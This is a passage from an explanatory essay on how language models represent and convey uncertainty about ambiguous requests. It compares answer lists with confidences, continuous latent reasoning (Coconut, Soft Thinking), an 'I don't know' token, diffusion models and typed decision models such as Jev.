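| Questions with missing evidence, with confidences | 0.22 → 0.27 | 1,782 → 622 | 0.17 → 0.19 |

The lists used fewer tokens because the model reasoned once instead of repeating much of the same reasoning three times. But in diagnosis, the top answer in a list was less accurate than a single answer. This loss seems to come from the list format rather than the training. When Puri and colleagues prompted the single-answer model (correctness only) to list three diagnoses, its top-answer accuracy also fell to 0.42. With that prompt, the model used 695 tokens and gave 0.67 correct diagnoses per set, so the main benefit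 of training for lists was raising that last number to 0.79.

The increase from 29% to 49% in the coding result partly reflects a weak comparison. The model trained to write one program was correct 29% of the time, while the untrained model's top program was correct 34% of the time when it listed three. Programs also counted as distinct if their structure differed at all. In one example, two of the three programs converted both numbers to text and compared the lengths, differing only in which intermediate result they stored.

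The confidences were well calibrated for diagnosis, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 for the top answer. They were poorly calibrated for the questions with missing evidence, where the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three only about 27% of the time. Results were also mixed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), where a small Llama model's stated distributions over the options had a lower calibration error than its single confidences on two sets of exam questions and a higher error on a third.

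### What the user learns from each format

In the snake example, answers listed with only confidences can look like doubt about the cast of one film. If the response gives the interpretation behind each answer, the user can see why the names differ. In the patient example, interpretations would add nothing because the doctor's question is clear and it is the illness that is unknown, but confidences can help the doctor decide what to test for first.

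A probability is useful only if the user knows which event it describes. In the diagnosis task, an answer counts as correct if it appears in a reference set of plausible conditions. So a perfectly calibrated 0.40 for tuberculosis means a 40% chance that the set includes tuberculosis, but a patient would probably read it as a 40% chance of having the disease.

When a request is ambiguous, a single number can also combine doubt about what the user means with doubt about the answer. The imaginary model's 0.5 for Holloway, for example, mostly reflects doubt about which film is meant, with little doubt about the actor. Neither Saparina and Lapata's system nor Puri and colleagues' reports the two kinds of doubt separately. A short reply could do so in words by putting the more likely film first and hedging only the doubtful names, as in "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film, and probably Scarlett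 Johansson in the 2016 one".

### Lists that are too long

Puri and colleagues' model gives a fixed number of answers, three in most of their tests. For the snake it would have to add a third name, which fits neither film, and for a clear question it would have to add two answers. Low confidences can mark the extra answers as unlikely, but the user still has to read them. A fixed number also doesn't guarantee that the right answer is on the list, unlike the sets that KnowNo builds with conformal prediction.

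Saparina and Lapata's model can give a single answer but often gives more, though never more than five. In AmbigQA, about 7% of questions have more than five interpretations, and one has 41. If the penalty is 0.1 for asking the user a clarifying question and 0.05 for each extra answer the user has to read, as in the earlier calculation, a list of three answers is as good as a question and a longer list is worse.

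Even then, the model can work out a list privately and use it to write the question. Saparina and Lapata tested this on ambiguous Ambrosia requests with simulated users. When the untrained 4-billion-parameter model wrote the clarifying questions without a list, the resulting answers covered every reading for 8.4% of the requests. When it got the trained model's list first, this rose to 59.5%, but better questions account for only part of the gain because the list included candidate queries. Showing the trained model's list directly covered every reading for 74.1% of the requests.

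### Readings that contradict each other

In one crime story in Abg-CoQA, the police name a suspect but CNN doesn't. Asked whether the suspect was identified by name, a model that lists only answers would write "yes" and "no", which is useless. If it also gives the interpretations, it can write "yes, by the police" and "no, not by CNN", both of which are true.

No single query returns the right films under both readings of the film request, so a blended answer doesn't work there either. An assistant can still run both queries and show two labelled results, because looking up films doesn't change any data.

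That stops being safe if the request is to delete horror films and thrillers with a $20 million budget. Of the four imaginary films, both readings delete the two with $20 million budgets, but the $5 million horror film is deleted only if the budget applies to thrillers alone. Carrying out both readings would delete all three, which is wrong if the user meant the budget to cover both genres. A list of interpretations is useful here only if the assistant shows it before acting. It could look up what each reading would delete, find that they differ on one film, and ask whether to delete that film too.

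## Architectures that delay or mark commitment

An assistant can delay committing to one reading of a request by first looking up what each reading would delete, using ordinary text and database queries. Several research groups have tried to build this delay, or a warning, into the model itself.

### The complaint against token prediction

After a language model picks "Sterling", its next input doesn't show that "Scarlett" was nearly as probable. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits of information, while the hidden state behind it often has several thousand numbers. The model also has no separate output for why the probabilities were spread. The reason could be a second film or a poor memory of the cast.

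Yann LeCun makes a related case in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). LeCun argues that models of this kind lack abstract latent variables, and so can't explore several interpretations of what they perceive. A latent variable is a quantity that the data never show directly and that stands for whatever the input leaves open. For the snake question, it could be the film. LeCun's alternative gives an energy to each combination of an input x, an output y and a latent value z. The energy is low when the three fit together, and an answer's overall energy is its lowest over all values of z:

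F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z)

With invented numbers, the snake question could look like this:

| Answer | Energy for the 1967 film | Energy for the 2016 film | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Holloway | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Scarlett Johansson | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A wrong third name | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both actors have a low overall energy, and the column with the zero identifies the film. For an obscure birthday, many dates would have similar energies, and changing z would not affect those energies. A system like this would have the separate output that token prediction lacks.

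LeCun was mainly concerned with perception and planning, and the idea is harder to apply to conversation. Ordinary text doesn't label which film a question is about, so the latent variable could encode anything that helps prediction, such as the length or tone of the reply. Token predictors can also learn something similar without a built-in latent variable. Shai and colleagues trained a tiny transformer only to predict the next symbol, yet it kept a probability for each hidden state of the symbols' source.

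A transformer does not necessarily discard its alternatives when it writes a token, because it computes each new token from its internal activity at earlier positions as well as from the last token it wrote. If a model is asked who voiced Kaa in *The Jungle Book* and begins with "Sterling", it can still use what it computed while processing the question and continue with "Holloway in the 1967 film, but Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one".

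### Coconut: reasoning without words

Reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps, so they commit to particular words long before the final answer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a method that replaces these written steps with hidden states. Right after the question, the model starts feeding its final hidden state, called a continuous thought, back in as the next input instead of picking a token. It does this a fixed number of times, then returns to writing words.

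Training starts with solutions written out in full. At each later stage, continuous thoughts replace one more written step, beginning with the first. The training loss counts only the remaining words, so a thought has to help predict what follows but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2 with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles built from statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus". In one puzzle, a character called Alex belongs to four groups, and only some chains of statements lead to the group in the question. When the researchers made the model switch to words after one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability of any group name, at 0.33. After two thoughts, the most probable name was "rorpus", at 0.87, which follows from "grimpus", another of Alex's four groups. A model that wrote its most probable step first would have started with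 "lempus". The comparison model, which wrote out its reasoning, reached a dead end in this puzzle and then produced a statement that the puzzle didn't contain.

Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time. The table shows accuracy on ProsQA and GSM8k, a set of school math problems.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA | Tokens used on ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
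| Answer directly | 16.5% | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Write out the reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's training, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Coconut's training, with no thoughts at all | 21.6% | 95.5% | 8.2 |

Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA by almost 20 points, but a version with pause tokens in place of continuous thoughts came within 0.4 points of Coconut. A pause token is the same every time, so it can't pass a blend of "lempus" and "grimpus" from one step to the next. Most of the gain must therefore come from the training schedule rather than the continuous thoughts. The model can also reread the whole puzzle at every step, so the move from "lempus" to "rorpus" doesn't prove that the first thought contained the other branch.

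In mathematics, the model scored ten points higher with the thoughts than with pause tokens, and higher still with written reasoning. The gain over pause tokens may come from holding several alternatives open, but it may also come from extra depth, because each thought passes through the whole network again.

### How one state can hold several branches

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a theory of how a continuous thought could hold several branches at once. "Superposition" here means a sum of vectors inside the network, whereas Shanahan and colleagues used the word for a probability distribution over characters or objects.

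The theory covers a search problem. The model gets a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to find which one can be reached from the starting point. For example, the links might be 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 6→7, with 1 as the start and 5 and 7 as the possible destinations.

| Step | Points in the continuous thought | A written search that tries 2 first |
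|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, a dead end |
| 3 | (finished: 5 is included, 7 is not) | back to 1, then 3 |
| 4 | – | 5 |

Each continuous step adds every point that is one link further away, so the model never has to choose between 2 and 3. *Reasoning by Superposition* proves that a two-layer transformer can solve such problems in as many continuous steps as the graph's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between its two most distant points. In the best existing result for written reasoning, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of points. For a graph with 100 points and a diameter of 6, that means 6 continuous steps compared with on the order of 10,000 written ones. The paper leaves open whether written reasoning needs that many.

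In its experiments, trained models learned solutions that matched the theoretical construction. That is better evidence for superposition than Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA, though it comes from an artificial task. Each training example shows one route, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to follow several. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how superposition develops during training.

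Delaying the choice helps here because the links eventually determine which choice is correct. Hao and colleagues make a similar point about ProsQA, where a step is easier to judge the closer it is to the end of a chain. But in the snake question, both branches end in a correct answer, and further search can't show which film the user watched. The model then leaves latent mode and writes one name, unless its training has also made a question or a list likely.

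Continuous thoughts may even give the user less information than written reasoning. Written reasoning can contain a sentence such as "There are two films, and I'll assume the older one", which a user who can see the reasoning would notice, whereas a continuous thought is a list of numbers. Hao and colleagues could convert some thoughts into words, which included plausible intermediate results in a mathematics problem, but this required a separate analysis that a user wouldn't see.

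### Soft Thinking and the pull of the top token

Coconut needs special training. *Soft Thinking* (2025) introduces a method that works on existing models without any. At each reasoning step, the model computes its usual next-token distribution, but instead of picking a token it takes the average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

next input = Σ pᵢ eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the vector for token i. The imaginary model's next input would be 0.5 times the vector for "Sterling", plus 0.4 times the vector for "Scarlett", plus 0.1 times the vector for the third name. According to *Soft Thinking*, using this weighted sum as input lets a model explore several lines of reasoning in parallel, and improved accuracy on mathematics and coding problems while shortening the reasoning.

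*SofT-GRPO* (2025) explains the appeal. Following every path separately quickly becomes impossible, since three options at each of ten steps already give 59,049 paths. A blended input replaces them with one run of the network, on the assumption that

Σ pᵢ f(eᵢ) ≈ f(Σ pᵢ eᵢ)

where f is the rest of the computation. The left side processes every option and averages the results, and the right side averages the options and processes the blend. The two sides are equal if f is linear, but a language model isn't. With f(x) = x² and equal weights on 0 and 2, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. *SofT-GRPO* acknowledges that reasoning may degrade or become repetitive when the blends differ too much from what the model is used to.

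*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) tested the claim about parallel paths by examining models' internal activity during Soft Thinking. The models relied mostly on the most probable token in each blend to predict the next step. In the snake example, the model would proceed roughly as if it had written "Sterling". This resembles greedy decoding, in which the 0.4 probability on "Scarlett" has no effect on what follows.

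The paper's remedy is to add randomness with a method called Gumbel-Softmax, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and then converts the results back into weights. The random numbers come from a distribution chosen so that each token's chance of getting the largest weight equals its original probability. "Scarlett" would therefore get the largest weight in 40% of runs. This improved results on eight reasoning benchmarks, but it does so by moving Soft Thinking back towards ordinary sampling, where each run follows a single path that varies between runs.

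These results don't transfer directly to Coconut, because Coconut's training teaches the model to use its own hidden states as input, while Soft Thinking gives a model blends that were not part of its training. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the causal structure of the hidden steps in Coconut and CODI, using models of up to 4 billion parameters. CODI trains continuous thoughts to match the internal states of a model that reasons in words. Causal experiments are the right way to test whether a thought holds two branches. If it does, removing one branch should make only the answers on that branch less likely.

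### A token for "I don't know"

Coconut and Soft Thinking try to postpone a choice. *I Don't Know* (2024) instead lets the model mark that it has no good choice. It adds one token, IDK, to the vocabulary and trains the model to assign probability to it wherever the model would otherwise be likely to predict the wrong word.

Training continues on ordinary text, where the correct next word is always known, so it needs no labelled questions. Suppose a text continues with "Austria", but the model gives most of its probability to "Germany". Standard training would push the model towards "Austria" alone. The new objective pushes part of the probability towards IDK, so that the model learns to output IDK in similar situations. The researchers expected the model to do the same when answering questions, and report that their experiments confirmed this.

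The user gets fewer wrong answers but may also lose some right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If IDK then replaces 25 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, 55 of the remaining 70 answers are correct, so accuracy among the answers given rises from 60% to 79%.

The IDK token stands for missing knowledge, but training can't guarantee that meaning, because in ordinary text an unclear reference or a free choice of wording produces a prediction error just as a missing fact does. A model that has learned both casts might therefore give IDK some probability on the snake question. "I don't know" would be wrong there, since the model could answer if it were given the year.

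A second token for "unclear request" would need a training signal that separates these causes. The clarified questions of Hou and colleagues could provide one. By their method, about two-thirds of the imaginary model's entropy came from differences between the clarified versions, so training could assign that share of the marked probability to "unclear request" and the rest to IDK. Goloburda and colleagues' sets of three questions could then test whether the new token's probability rises only for the question in each set that lacks a detail. The clarification method's errors would carry over, though, including its tendency to misclassify unstable guesses as ambiguity.

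The token would also have to come before the answer starts, since "unclear request" is of little use after "Sterling". It wouldn't name the films, so the model would still need to learn to follow it with a question such as "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?"

A dedicated token is useful even though the model can already write "It depends", because there are many ways to open a clarifying question and each takes a small part of the probability. If "It depends" has a probability of 0.02, "Which film" 0.03 and "Do you mean" 0.02, none of them is likely to appear, and software that watches for one phrase misses most of the signal. A dedicated token collects the 0.07 in one place, so the software can read it before the model has written anything and act on it even if "Sterling" is more probable.

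### Filling in text in any order

Diffusion language models generate text without following left-to-right order. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025) presents one example, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. In training, the model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. To write a reply, it starts with all blanks and predicts a token for each. It keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the rest, and repeats until the text is complete. The positions it is least certain about therefore tend to be filled last.

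The order in which a model fills in its output can greatly affect its accuracy. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested models of this type on Sudoku. The models solved fewer than 7% of the puzzles when they filled cells regardless of certainty, and about 90% when they filled the cells they were most certain about first. Each correct cell narrows the options for the rest.

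In the snake example, such a model might first write

____ voiced Kaa in the ____ film

with a name and a year still missing. Suppose that the 1967 film has a weight of 5/9 and the 2016 film 4/9, and that the model knows both casts. If it fills in the year first, the name follows, and the sentence is true. If it draws both at the same time, each without regard to the other, the chance of combining the older film with Johansson or the newer one with Holloway is

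5/9 × 4/9 + 4/9 × 5/9 = 40/81

or about 49%. A model that writes from left to right doesn't make this particular mistake, because it always sees the first choice before it makes the second.

Even if the model avoids the mix-up, leaving the name until last doesn't tell the user anything. The half-finished sentence has room for one actor and one film, so the model has already committed to giving a direct answer before settling on which one. To produce a question or name both films, it would have to favor that kind of sentence when it fills in the early words. The model thus chooses between answering and asking before it resolves the uncertain details, which is the wrong order for an ambiguous request. Unlike in Sudoku, where the filled cells supply the missing information, here the user has to supply it.

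An interface could highlight the positions that the model filled last or with the lowest probabilities. In this sentence, the highlights would fall on the name and the year, a useful hint that the year matters. But they would also fall on the date in a reply about an obscure birthday, and the user would have to work out why.

### How decision models work

*Typed Decision Models* (2026) lists three defining features of decision models such as TypeSafe's Jev. The model assigns probabilities to exactly the options the caller supplies, it answers several questions about the same input without seeing its other answers, and the caller's software is supposed to use the whole distribution, not just the top answer. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) also lists Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API. When Dai and colleagues compared such models,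 Decider was the cheapest in all three of their simulated worlds.

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. "Choice" picks from a list, "Score" places the input on a scale, and "Noul" returns a number from 0 to 1 to indicate whether a statement is true. TypeSafe recommends asking questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds and splitting more complicated ones into parts.

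In an example from Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a customer complains that a third payout has failed this week and that two contractors need their money by Friday. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the complaint belonged with the billing team and 0.89 that the customer needed a reply today. On a four-step scale of frustration, it gave "Frustrated" 0.66. That last figure could mean that the customer's mood is hard to judge from the message, or that "Frustrated" and "Angry" overlap, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

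*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) explains that Jev is guaranteed to give probability only to the options a caller offers, but the guarantee doesn't cover how it divides probability among them. If a caller offers only "Sterling Holloway" and "Scarlett Johansson", Jev can't return a third name, but it can still give the wrong name a probability of 0.99. Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev "*can't* hallucinate", which is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

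Almeida attributes Jev's probabilities to a new architecture and a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent. In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) complains that TypeSafe has not released the model's weights and refuses to share its research. Hume made 10,000 requests to Jev to work out its design, and describes it as a pretrained language model whose probabilities come directly from its internal representations. Without the weights, nobody outside the company can probe whether Jev represents an ambiguous question differently from a hard one.

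### Asking a decision model about the readings

A decision model can nevertheless return the information that a next-token distribution hides, if the caller asks for it. For the snake question, three questions are enough:

| Question | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Which film does the user mean? | 1967: 5/9, 2016: 4/9 |
| If the user means the 1967 film, who voiced the snake? | Holloway 0.9, third name 0.1 |
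| If the user means the 2016 film, who voiced the snake? | Johansson 0.9, third name 0.1 |

The first row shows the uncertainty about what the user meant, and the other two show the uncertainty about the facts. Asking only for the film and the actor wouldn't be enough, because Jev answers each question in isolation. The probabilities could be 5/9 and 4/9 for the films and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the actors even if the choice of film made no difference to the answer.

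Software could use the first row to decide whether to show the user a question. Of these designs, this is the most direct way to turn a distribution into a signal, because the model needs no further training. But somebody has to write the rule and choose its threshold. Saha found that people often keep the default of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task. At that threshold, the software would treat the 1967 film as settled, because 5/9 is above 0.5.

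Somebody also has to think of both films beforehand. If the list contains only the 2016 film and a television series, the probabilities still add up to one, and the 1967 film can't appear among them. The caller could add an "unclear" option, defined as "the question fits more than one film", but *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* found that decision models tend to follow an option's name instead of its definition. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found the same for three versions of Laya, a decision model with open weights, and for an ordinary Qwen model that scored the options. Another system, VON, returned identical probabilities however the options were named, so the problem isn't inevitable. Of 27 papers on decision models that could have tested whether renaming the options changed the decision, only one did.

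If an option's name affects the decision model more than its definition does, an option called "unclear" may attract probability whenever a question is difficult, even when the only problem is that the model cannot recall a fact such as a birthday. Listing each reading as a separate option avoids relying on that word. A general language model could write the readings, much as it writes the clarified questions in Hou and colleagues' method, and the decision model could then weigh them. The user would see a question whenever two readings had substantial weight. If the language model left out a reading, such as the 1967 film, the decision model could not add it.
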